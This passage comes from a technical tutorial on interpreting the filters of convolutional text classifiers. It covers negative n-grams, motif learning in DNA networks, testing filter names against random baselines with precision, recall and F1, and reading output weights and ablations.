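Later work on large language models groups the texts by content instead. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations and sorts them into five clusters. A second language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating texts. An earlier project had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, as possibly responding to a single concept, but the neuron's clusters included quantities, personal experiences, and words such as "a" and "an".

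To score a description, the researchers generated texts that fitted it and measured how often these activated the neuron more than control texts did, where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that writes only one. This comparison favours the newer method because it had five chances to fit, and the average across all five descriptions was only 0.65. A fairer baseline is the best of five descriptions taken from other neurons, which also scored 0.65, still below the method's 0.85.

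The inputs that activate a unit most strongly may not be typical of what it responds to. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that different topics tend to fall in different parts of a neuron's activation range in language models. For one neuron in a Llama model, science and technology news stories near the average activation were about computer chips, while those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi.

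A convolutional classifier can make less use of this kind of coding because its output layer multiplies each pooled value by a fixed weight, so a higher value always moves the class scores further in the same direction. But a pattern can still be common in the middle of a filter's range and absent from the top, so it is worth printing a random sample of the n-grams above the threshold alongside the top list.

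### What a filter suppresses

The other explanation for the gap is that some slots serve to rule words out. A top list can't show this, because n-grams with those words score low. For each high-scoring n-gram, Jacovi and colleagues searched below the threshold for n-grams that differed from it by one word, which they call negative n-grams. For one filter in the product-review network, they found these among others:

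| N-gram | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| is only useful | 2.30 | −2.82 | 3.96 | 3.44 |
| is not useful | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
| is extremely limited | 2.30 | 3.24 | −2.80 | 2.74 |
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |

Replacing "extremely" with "not" lowers the score by 6.64 points. About half of that drop comes from losing "extremely", since a word with a score of 0 in the second slot would leave the n-gram at 6.26. The remaining 3.4 points are a penalty for "not" itself. Jacovi and colleagues single out n-grams that fall below the threshold only because of such penalties. These are the clearest cases of suppression, since the other words would have been enough for the n-gram to pass.

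The position of the negation matters. In the first slot, "not" costs this filter 2.6 points, so "not very satisfied" still scores 4.66.

Max-pooling also limits the effect of suppression. If "is not useful" scores low, pooling selects the highest-scoring n-gram in the review instead, so one strong phrase elsewhere cancels the effect. Because ReLU prevents pooled values from falling below zero, a positive filter can raise the score for the positive class or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, so evidence that a review is negative has to come from other filters.

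Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, found similar suppression in image classifiers. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images with the highest activations and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In the VGG19 network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the unit least. Since random patches had much less effect, disturbing the image can't by itself explain the larger drop.

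In these networks, a word can lower a filter's score only for n-grams that contain it, so a test for this suppression has to change a word inside the highest-scoring n-gram. Adding "is not useful" to the end of a review can't lower the max-pooled value, because the n-gram that previously scored highest is still there.

Hesse and colleagues recommend looking at the inputs with the lowest activations as well as the highest. This is easy for a text filter if the ranking uses activations from before ReLU, and the code from Jacovi and colleagues prints the highest- and lowest-scoring words and n-grams. But the bottom of the ranking is often less informative than the near misses. For the two-word example filter in the first section, the lowest of the five 2-grams was "not bad", where both words score negatively. "Not good" is more useful because it differs from "very good" by only one word. The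 published code does not search for such pairs, but they are easy to find once a program has scored every n-gram.

Jacovi and colleagues propose describing each filter more fully, by its class identity, its threshold (with its purity and the share of values that pass it), and the highest-scoring n-grams of every cluster, with their slot scores and negative n-grams. Reading all this is practical for ten filters but would be a lot of work for 300.

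### One pattern spread over several filters

Even this fuller description covers only one filter at a time. The network may have divided a pattern among several filters, so that no single list shows all of it. This is hard to check with reviews, because nobody knows exactly which phrases a network should have learned. It is easier with DNA, which can be written as text using four letters, because researchers can plant known patterns in random sequences and check whether the filters contain them.

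In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) generated 25,000 random DNA sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs, short patterns to which certain proteins bind, in each. They trained networks to predict which of 12 proteins had a motif in a given sequence. The first layer of each network had 30 filters, each 19 letters wide, and fed into a second convolutional layer.

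To interpret a filter, they found the best-matching stretch of each test sequence and kept the stretches that reached at least 70% of the filter's highest possible activation. They then combined these into a profile of how often each letter occurred at each position and used a search program to compare it with known motifs. The same cutoff would fail on Jacovi and colleagues' product-review network, where the best n-gram in the corpus reached only about 70% of the possible maximum on average.

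Koo and Eddy varied the size of the pooling window. Their networks passed each filter's highest activation within each window to the second layer, rather than a single maximum for the whole sequence. This preserved the position of a match almost exactly when the window was small, but less precisely when it was large.

| First pooling window (letters) | Prediction quality | Filters that match a planted motif |
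|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.0% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 92.0% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.0% |

Prediction quality here is the probability that a network gives a sequence with a given motif a higher score for that motif than a sequence without it, so 1 is perfect. All seven networks did well on this measure, which doesn't show the very large difference in what their filters contained.

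Koo and Eddy attribute the difference to whether the second layer can combine partial motifs. If one filter detects "CAC" and another detects "GTG", a second layer that receives their positions can detect "CACGTG". The network then predicts correctly without a longer filter, so training doesn't favour one. A large pooling window discards the position information needed to determine whether the two pieces were adjacent, so the network can predict well only if a single filter detects the whole motif.

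Further experiments support this account. In the network with no pooling after the first layer, 85% of the second-layer filters matched planted motifs. In another network, with a pooling window of 2, Koo and Eddy narrowed the second-layer filters to a single position so they could not combine neighbouring pieces. The share of first-layer filters that matched planted motifs then rose from 0.7% to about 75%. First-layer filters only three letters wide still gave good predictions with a window of 2 (0.968), but not with a window of 50 (0.648), where the second layer could not make up for their size.

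A filter can also resemble a real pattern that is irrelevant to the network's task. With a window of 4, 45% of the filters matched some motif in a large database, but only 13% matched one that Koo and Eddy had planted. If they had not known which motifs were planted, many of the false matches would have looked like discoveries.

The effect was similar in human DNA, where 2% of the filters matched a relevant motif without first-layer pooling and 75% did with a pooling window of 25. Prediction quality fell slightly with the more readable filters, from 0.918 to 0.903. This drop may depend on the task, because *Characterizing Promoter and Enhancer Sequences by a Deep Learning Method* (2021) tried the same seven window sizes on two other kinds of regulatory DNA and got its best predictions with a window of 10.

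Later work on DNA reached much the same conclusion. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, a review from Koo's research group, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) state that first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs unless the design strongly favours it, for example through large pooling windows. In *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) instead changed the training by adding a penalty for filters that respond to overlapping stretches of the same sequence. For one protein, their network found four motifs whose closest database match was relevant, compared with two for a standard convolutional network.

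Filters can learn the same motif even when their windows are large. Li (2026), in *DeepGeSeq*, trained a network with 20 filters and a window of 30 on sequences with four planted motifs. The filters recovered the motifs, but two learned the same one. Koo and Eddy also saw several filters per motif, but caution against treating the number of filters as a sign of the motif's importance. It may only reflect how easily training finds that motif from a random start.

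### What the DNA results imply for text

Kim's network resembles the DNA networks with large windows because it pools over the whole text and has no second convolutional layer to combine fragments in the right order. By Koo and Eddy's reasoning, its filters should detect whole phrases if the network needs those phrases to predict well and they fit within the filter's width. The networks of Kalchbrenner and colleagues and of Gong and Ji have a second convolutional layer, so their first-layer lists are more likely to show fragments of what the network recognises.

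The comparison has a weakness, because classifying a review rarely requires a whole phrase. In random DNA, fragments of a motif often turn up by chance, so a network has to find the complete motif. In a review, the word "useful" is already good evidence, and Zhang and Wallace's one-word filters came within four points of their best result. Kim's output layer can also add fragments together, so a filter that responds to "extremely" and another that responds to "useful" can both raise the positive score, even if the two words are in different sentences. Large-window pooling therefore gives less assurance about text filters than about DNA filters. Researchers could directly measure how often text networks split phrases across filters by planting artificial phrases in ordinary reviews and making the labels depend on the complete phrase.

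In a network that is already trained, one can look for filters that belong together. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) describes a method for this and applies it to a DNA model. The method groups units whose scores rise and fall together, then tests whether each group carries information about the correct answer beyond what the rest of the layer provides. To limit the number of chance findings, it starts with the whole layer, moves on to smaller groups only if the larger one passes, and sets stricter requirements for smaller groups.

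Duplicate filters show why the grouping matters. If two filters respond to the same phrase, each adds almost nothing once the other is known, so both may fail the test individually but pass as a pair. Purity doesn't measure this overlap, because it is computed for each filter separately and may be high for both. The method can use a unit's highest activation anywhere in the sequence as a score, and max-pooling already computes this in a text classifier. Even without the formal test, one can easily correlate the filters' pooled values across a few thousand texts and compare the top lists of strongly correlated filters.

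## Naming a filter and testing the name

After reading a filter's top n-grams, people usually give the filter a name, such as "negation" or "praise". The name is a claim about everything the filter responds to, but people choose it to fit a handful of n-grams, so its fit to those n-grams is weak evidence that it is right. A proper test needs n-grams they had not seen when they chose the name.

### Names that fit by chance

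Suppose each filter's top list consisted of five random n-grams, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The probability that all five lean the same way is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 1 in 16. In a layer with 288 filters, like that of Kalchbrenner and colleagues, about 18 would have lists of a single polarity, and a reader would probably take them for detectors of praise or criticism. This example illustrates the effect of chance but doesn't estimate it for any real network, because a real filter's top n-grams aren't random.

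Uniform lists are more likely when the n-grams are related. If the five n-grams come from only two sentences and each has the polarity of its sentence, the probability rises to 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, and 144 of the 288 lists would look uniform.

A reader who has not decided what to look for can also find many kinds of pattern, such as a shared polarity, topic, grammatical form or word. Suppose ten unrelated properties are each true of 30% of n-grams, and the reader accepts a name if it fits at least three of the five entries in a list. A given property would pass in 16% of random lists, but at least one of the ten would pass in 83%.

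### One neuron, three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a single neuron can suggest quite different names on different corpora. BERT's last layer represents each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of one neuron. For each neuron, they listed the ten sentences that activated it most.

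For neuron 221, the top entries among 164,246 Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top entries began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, they described people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A reader who saw only one of these lists could have given the neuron a clear name, but that name would not have fit the other two lists.

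To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. A random direction is a set of 768 random weights that scores a sentence much as a filter scores an n-gram. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set without knowing which kind it was, and a pattern had to cover at least three sentences.

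| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a list that is easy to name doesn't show that training gave the neuron a particular role. The 14% baseline for random sentences is also low, because it counts only the sets where both annotators agreed. Individual annotators found a pattern in random sentences in 19 of 58 judgements, or about a third. That rate is the fairer comparison for a filter that only one person has named.

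Across the four corpora (the fourth was a general sample of Wikipedia), each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. This average may be based on few neurons, because the counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, which suggests that the 25 "neurons" are neuron-corpus pairs.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two properties of the vectors. First, sentences from different corpora occupy different regions of the vector space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction are of a different kind in each corpus. A simple classifier could identify the source corpus of most sentences from their vectors. Second, sentences with similar content have similar vectors, so when one scores highly, others like it usually do too, and the top ten share a theme.

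To test the second part, they compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, where 1 means the distributions are identical. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are so low that local similarity may be only part of the explanation.

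Some associations between neurons and tokens hold across corpora, but most of those visible in one corpus do not. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth of a neuron's activations to the highest. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four corpora, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

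### What carries over to a filter

A filter is also a fixed direction. Its activation on an n-gram is the dot product of the n-gram's concatenated word vectors with the filter's weights, plus the bias. Ranking n-grams by a filter is therefore the same operation as ranking sentences by a direction in BERT.

Even filters that have learned nothing can produce lists of top n-grams with a theme, because n-grams with similar vectors tend to get similar scores. If a filter's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, the correlation between two n-grams' scores over many such filters equals the cosine similarity of their long vectors. "So good" and "so great" have similar vectors, so a random filter that ranks one near the top will often rank the other there as well.

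The main difference is that Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT without training it on labelled examples. Training on labels adjusts a classifier's filters towards separating praise from criticism. "Good" and "bad" have similar pre-trained vectors, so a random filter would probably mix the two more often than a trained one. If a filter's output weights favour the positive class, a list that contains only praise is therefore better evidence than a list that merely has a theme.

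Labels are much weaker evidence for which description is right, though. "Negation", "criticism" and "complaints about price" could all describe a filter that raises the negative score, and training does not select among them as long as the predictions are correct.

A filter also covers only a few words at a time, so it can't respond to a sentence's overall meaning or length. Many classifiers process only one kind of text, so a name that fails on novels can still be useful for a classifier of product reviews, provided nobody claims that it holds more widely.

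### Six steps for testing a name

A careful test goes through these steps:

1. Write the name down before seeing new data.
2. Use it to predict which n-grams will activate the filter in held-out text and in other corpora.
3. Compute the precision and recall of those predictions.
4. Edit single words in the n-grams and see whether the activation changes as the name implies.
5. Repeat the naming and scoring with random filters.
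6. Have annotators work blind.

The name needs a rule for deciding which n-grams it covers. For "negation", the rule must specify whether "hardly" and "without" count, and whether the negation can appear anywhere in the n-gram. Otherwise, the reader can stretch the name to fit whatever n-grams turn up. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) note that people disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and that "the explanations often need their own explanations". The test also needs an activation threshold above which the filter counts as firing. The purity threshold from the previous section is one option.

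The predictions should cover n-grams that were not in the original list, so only the new n-grams in another corpus test the name. For a classifier trained on electronics reviews, restaurant reviews would be a reasonable second corpus. Merging the corpora into a single ranking also helps, because the highest activations in one corpus may be well below those in another. In BERT, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two corpora.

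### Precision and recall of a name

Precision is the share of the n-grams on which the filter fires that fit the name. Recall is the share of the n-grams that fit the name on which the filter fires:

precision = (n-grams that fit the name and fire the filter) / (all n-grams that fire the filter)

recall = (n-grams that fit the name and fire the filter) / (all n-grams that fit the name)

Suppose a filter named "negation" fires on 200 distinct n-grams, of which 150 contain a negation, and the corpus has 1,000 distinct n-grams with a negation. The filter's precision is 150/200 = 0.75, which seems to support the name, but its recall is only 150/1,000 = 0.15. It doesn't fire on the other 850, so the name is a poor guide to whether it will fire on a new n-gram with a negation.

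Low recall doesn't mean that the filter is useless, since other filters may respond to the remaining negations. It means that the name is too broad. Suppose 160 n-grams contain a negation next to a word of praise, as in "not very good", and the filter fires on 140 of them. The narrower name is much better. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

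| Name | N-grams that fit it | Of these, fire the filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,000 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Negation next to a word of praise | 160 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The words "not good" | 20 | 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Precision alone would favour the first name and recall alone the third. F1 favours the second.

After revising the name, the reader needs to test it on new n-grams, because the revision was based on the old ones. The scores are also worth computing twice, once for distinct n-grams and once for all occurrences. Counting all occurrences better reflects how the filter behaves in use, but one very common phrase can dominate the result.

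In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined 18 measures for scoring a name. They started with names whose correct instances they knew, in eight settings that covered image and language models, and made each name worse in two ways. They removed a random half of its instances to imitate a name that is too narrow, and separately doubled the number of instances by adding random inputs to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often some of the measures did so.

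| Measure | Score fell when half the instances were removed | Score fell when the instances were doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Here precision and recall have the meanings defined above. Oikarinen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the name as a prediction of when the unit fires.

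Checking whether the entries in a top list fit the name measures only precision, which cannot show that a name is too broad. If a unit fires only on pets, the name "animal" still fits every input in its list. Accuracy is also misleading, because most inputs neither fit the name nor fire the unit. If the corpus in the negation example has 20,000 distinct n-grams, the name "negation" matches the unit's behaviour on 95.5% of them, while a name that fits no n-gram matches it on about 99%.

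Only five of the 18 measures passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap of the two sets divided by their union, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every threshold. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked correct names above wrong ones, mostly using output units whose function they knew. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1, F1 0.81 and precision 0.67. Correlation uses the activations themselves, so it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Reporting it alongside precision and recall takes almost no extra work for a convolutional filter.

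### Editing single words

A name can have high precision and recall and still describe the wrong word, because words often occur together. If "negation" is the correct name for a filter, replacing the negation should stop the filter from firing, and replacing other words should have less effect.

In a standard convolutional filter, replacing one word changes the activation by the difference between the two words' slot scores. Suppose a filter fires above 4 and scores "not worth it" at 5.0, with 0.3 from "not", 3.9 from "worth" and 0.8 from "it". If "well" scores 0.1 in the first slot, "well worth it" reaches 4.8 and also fires the filter. The filter responds to "worth", so "negation" is the wrong name for it, even if most of the n-grams that fire it contain "not" because reviewers in this corpus often write "not worth".

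The replacement should be a word that people use in that position. An odd word, like "crt" in the previous section, can have an arbitrary slot score, which would make the result a poor test of the name. In deeper networks, the effect of an edit depends on the surrounding words, so each edited text has to go through the network again.

### Random filters and blind annotators

The comparison with random filters separates what a filter learned from what the word vectors already contained. Each random filter has random weights but the same width and word vectors as the trained filter, and its threshold is set so that it fires on as many n-grams. Each is named from its own top n-grams, because testing the trained filter's name on random filters would be much too easy a comparison. When Huang and colleagues paired names with random neurons, the average F1 was 0.00.

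*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for this kind of comparison. With B random filters, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random filters that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a name has an F1 of 0.78, and the names of three out of 100 random filters score at least that high. Then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. That would be fair evidence if the researcher had chosen this one filter in advance. But if a network had 300 filters and none had learned anything, about 15 would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. A strict correction divides 0.05 by 300, and a p-value that small requires at least 5,999 random filters. That is practical if a program names the filters, but if people name them, it is more realistic to test a few filters chosen beforehand.

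The right comparison depends on the question. Fine-tuned word vectors already contain part of what the classifier learned, so random filters that use them benefit from it. Using the original pre-trained vectors removes this advantage. Another option is to train the network on shuffled labels, which gives filters that have adapted to the text but can't have learned anything general about the classes.

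Blind annotation is the last step, but it has to be planned before anyone reads a top list. Annotators should receive lists from trained filters, lists from random filters and sets of random n-grams in mixed order, without output weights or class labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues hid the type of list from their annotators but not the corpus, so the annotators may have expected certain themes. There should be at least two annotators, because people differ in how readily they see patterns. The six annotators in the BERT study found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

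A second annotator, given only the name and a mixture of n-grams, can also mark the ones that should fire the filter. If the marks are no better than chance, the name doesn't tell other people what the filter detects.

### Names written by programs

In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) automated the naming of units in deeper convolutional networks that read text letter by letter. For each unit, they took the ten training sentences with the highest average activation and split them into phrases, words and parts of words. They repeated each piece until it was as long as an average sentence ("the ball the ball the ball"), ran it through the network and kept the three pieces that activated the unit most as its names. One unit's names were "legal", "law" and "legislative".

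To test the names, they measured how much higher a unit's average activation was on text with its three pieces than on training sentences without them, and divided the difference by the unit's full activation range. The result was largest for text that repeated the pieces, smaller for ordinary sentences that contained them, and smallest for random sentences. This held in all seven data sets, which covered classification and translation.

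The result for ordinary sentences is useful evidence that the names describe something, although those sentences came from the training set and could include the ten that had supplied the names. The result for repeated text is weaker evidence, because Na and colleagues had chosen the pieces for their high activations when repeated. The method also gives every unit three names, even if the unit responds to nothing in particular, and Na and colleagues did not compare the results with those from an untrained network.

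Sajjad and colleagues add that repeated text is often ungrammatical, so a unit might respond to the repetition itself. In a classifier with max-pooling, repeating "not" would create the n-gram "not not not", which may score highly but rarely occurs in a review.

Na and colleagues also tried and rejected several other methods, two of which favoured long phrases. When they blanked out each phrase and measured the drop in activation, "hit the ball" tended to score higher than "hit", because removing the phrase also removes the word. When they measured how strongly each phrase was associated with the top sentences, long phrases scored higher because they are rare. A phrase that occurs only once in the corpus looks perfectly associated with the unit if that occurrence is in a top sentence. People who name filters by hand can introduce the same biases if they prefer the longest phrase that seems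 to fit.

Language models can write more abstract names. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to name the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their seminar notes, *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 read the 20 texts, out of 50,000 texts, that most activated a neuron and wrote a short description. A separate language model then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

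This procedure automates the test with a second annotator. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Even those with high scores could fail on other kinds of text, according to the same summary.

Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the about 1,700 neuron descriptions that scored at least 0.8. For each one, a language model wrote phrases that fitted the description and placed them in sentences, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and checked whether that text fitted the description. By the definitions used here, precision was 0.50, recall was 0.64 and F1 was 0.56. A neuron named for four-digit years, for example, fired on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another.

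An F1 of 0.56 is far better than the 0.00 for random pairings, so the descriptions were partly right. But half of the inputs that activated these neurons did not fit the descriptions, even though the descriptions were among the best 0.6% by the original score. Within this group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help to pick out the better descriptions. That may be partly because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation.

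The original score can miss such errors because, as Huang and colleagues explain, it was computed for each neuron from five texts with very high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its name is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can reveal the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If one text in 1,000 contains it, the probability of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness. When they computed correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs, doubling the number of instances a name covered lowered its score for only 60% of units, compared with 99.9% under ordinary random sampling.

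Atkinson and Feucht also describe SASC, which is closer to naming a filter because it starts from top n-grams. A language model summarises the n-grams, then writes new text to fit the summary. The summary's score is the unit's average activation on this text minus its average on unrelated text. In a test with units built to respond to known descriptions, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions. That figure may be too high, because the n-grams came from the same data set as the descriptions.

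Testing a name on newly written text has the opposite weakness to testing it on a top list. The new text contains only clear examples of what the name describes, so the test may not show that the filter also fires on many other things. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores from such tests favour names that are too specific. In the negation example, the name "not good" is too specific, yet text written to fit it would fire the filter every time.

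### When random networks get good names

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied automated naming to untrained versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, one version kept the trained word vectors and replaced all the other weights with random numbers, one replaced every weight, and one restored the weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of word vectors, with new noise each time a word appeared.

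They then trained sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that isolate features, on the layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model named the features, then used each name to judge whether the words highlighted in a text activated that feature. In the largest model, the scores were similar for the trained and random versions and near chance for the noise control. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer lead.

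The names of the random features may have been correct. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and its features tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens, which makes them easy to name correctly. In the trained models, features from later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, so they probably captured something more abstract, but the naming scores did not reflect this.

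Something similar could happen with text filters. If a random filter happens to give "terrible" a very high slot score, its list will be full of "terrible", and the name "the word terrible" may have high precision and recall even though it describes an accident of the random weights. Precision and recall measure only how well a name fits the filter, so a comparison with random filters is needed to show whether training contributed to that fit.

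Heap and colleagues found that a high average score does not distinguish trained networks from random ones. They tested only one family of models and do not claim that the two kinds of network contain the same features. A suitable measure can sometimes distinguish them. For a filter, one could count the different words that fit its name among the n-grams that fire it. The name "praise" is better supported for a trained filter that fires on "excellent", "superb" and "works perfectly" than for one that fires only on phrases containing "excellent".

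*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner and found apparently meaningful brain activity, because they had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. In the paper's experiment, simple classifiers used BERT's internal vectors to predict whether each of 1,000 film-review sentences was positive or negative. They beat random guessing at every layer. But when the experiment was repeated on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the copies.

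BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its later layers did pull further ahead of the random copies. But a random network can preserve enough information about the words in a sentence for a classifier to learn which of them are favourable. A test of grammatical categories had the same problem, and only the middle layers stayed clearly above the random networks. Beating random guessing is therefore too easy a test for a filter's name.

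*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports a related test of methods that rank the words of a text by their importance to the prediction. The researchers took transformers trained to classify text, replaced the final layers with untrained ones, and removed words in order of importance until the prediction changed. Every method still did better than a random ranking, and the best one needed to remove only about half as many words as the random ranking did. The rankings may still be correct, because some words really do affect an untrained classifier's predictions, but as with Heap and colleagues' features, a correct explanation doesn't necessarily describe anything the network learned.

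### Top lists as a source of hypotheses

Top lists can still be useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Huang and colleagues likewise think GPT-4's descriptions can help people explore how a model works, despite the errors they found. Sajjad and colleagues consider reading activations by hand useful when combined with other methods.

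The defence is particularly strong for small convolutional classifiers, where the lists are quick to make and the tests are quick to run. A wrong name does little harm if someone tests it before relying on it. A reader with 300 filters can test only the names on which a conclusion depends and describe the others as suggestions.

Top lists are also better at ruling names out than at confirming them. If none of a filter's twenty highest-scoring n-grams contains a negation, "negation" is a bad description of what activates it most, and no random comparison is needed to show that. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the problem with neuron 221 in much the same way, by making top lists from two more corpora.

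## Testing whether a filter matters to the decision

A correct name describes what a filter detects, but not how the classifier uses it. A filter that fires on every negation and nothing else has no effect on the predictions if its output weights are the same for both classes. To find a filter's effect, one has to follow its pooled value through the output layer. In Kim's design, this means subtracting the filter's output weight for one class from its weight for the other and multiplying the difference by the pooled value.

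### Reading output weights as differences

Output weights are easy to misread one at a time. In a network that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained on restaurant reviews, one filter has an output weight of 0.209 for "positive" and 0.385 for "negative". It raises both scores, but it raises the negative score more. With two classes, softmax depends only on the margin, which is the positive score minus the negative score:

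P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

Only the difference between the filter's two weights therefore affects the prediction, and here it is 0.209 − 0.385 = −0.176. Each unit of activation lowers the margin by 0.176, so this is a negative filter. A pooled value of 4 lowers the margin by 0.70, which roughly halves the odds of "positive" (its probability divided by that of "negative").

With more than two classes, a filter has a separate weight difference for each pair of classes. Suppose a filter in a product classifier has weights of 0.5 for clothing, 0.4 for toys and −0.6 for music. It hardly separates clothing from toys, but it strongly favours both over music. Calling it a clothing filter because its clothing weight is the highest would miss most of its effect.

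The size of the difference between output weights can't be compared across filters. Doubling all of a filter's weights and its bias while halving its output weights would leave every prediction the same but halve the difference.

A large weight difference also doesn't show that the filter's n-grams are more common in one class. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example that can be adapted to reviews. Suppose one filter's pooled value is the amount of praise in a review, plus 1 if the review mentions a battery. A second filter's pooled value is 1 if the review mentions a battery and 0 otherwise. Weight differences of 1 and −1 then recover the amount of praise exactly, because the battery terms cancel. A reader who sees "battery" at the top of the second filter's list and a difference of −1 would probably conclude that the network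 treats batteries as a complaint, even if good and bad reviews mention them equally often. Comparing the second filter's average pooled value in the two classes would reveal the mistake.

### From weights to contributions

A filter's contribution to the decision on one text is its weight difference multiplied by its pooled value:

c = (W(positive) − W(negative)) × p

The margin is the sum of all the contributions plus the difference between the two output biases. Contributions don't have the scaling problem, because doubling a filter's pooled value and halving its output weights leaves its contribution unchanged.

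Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, similarly rank a language model's features by weight alone to describe its behaviour on a whole data set, and by weight times activation to explain a single decision. For text filters, contributions are better for both purposes. Averaging their absolute values over many texts gives a description of the whole data set.

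Such an average still needs a measure of spread alongside it. A filter that contributes 1.5 to every review has a high average contribution, but the standard deviation is zero. It acts like a bias term and doesn't help to tell one review from another.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an interface that shows users the features that most influence whether the detector labels a text as human or AI-written. Each feature has a card with a description, a score for how well the description fits, its net contribution, and the number of human and AI-written training texts in which it appears. Users could compare the two counts to find a feature that, like the battery filter, has a large weight but is equally common in both classes.

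### Switching filters off

Ablation means switching a filter off and measuring how the output changes. The simplest version sets the filter's pooled value to zero. Suppose three filters contribute 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5 to the margin for a review, and the biases cancel. The margin is then 3.3, so the network predicts "positive".

| Contributions removed | Margin | Probability of "positive" | Prediction |
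|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 0.96 | positive |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.79 | positive |
| 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.82 | positive |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 0.98 | positive |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.38 | negative |

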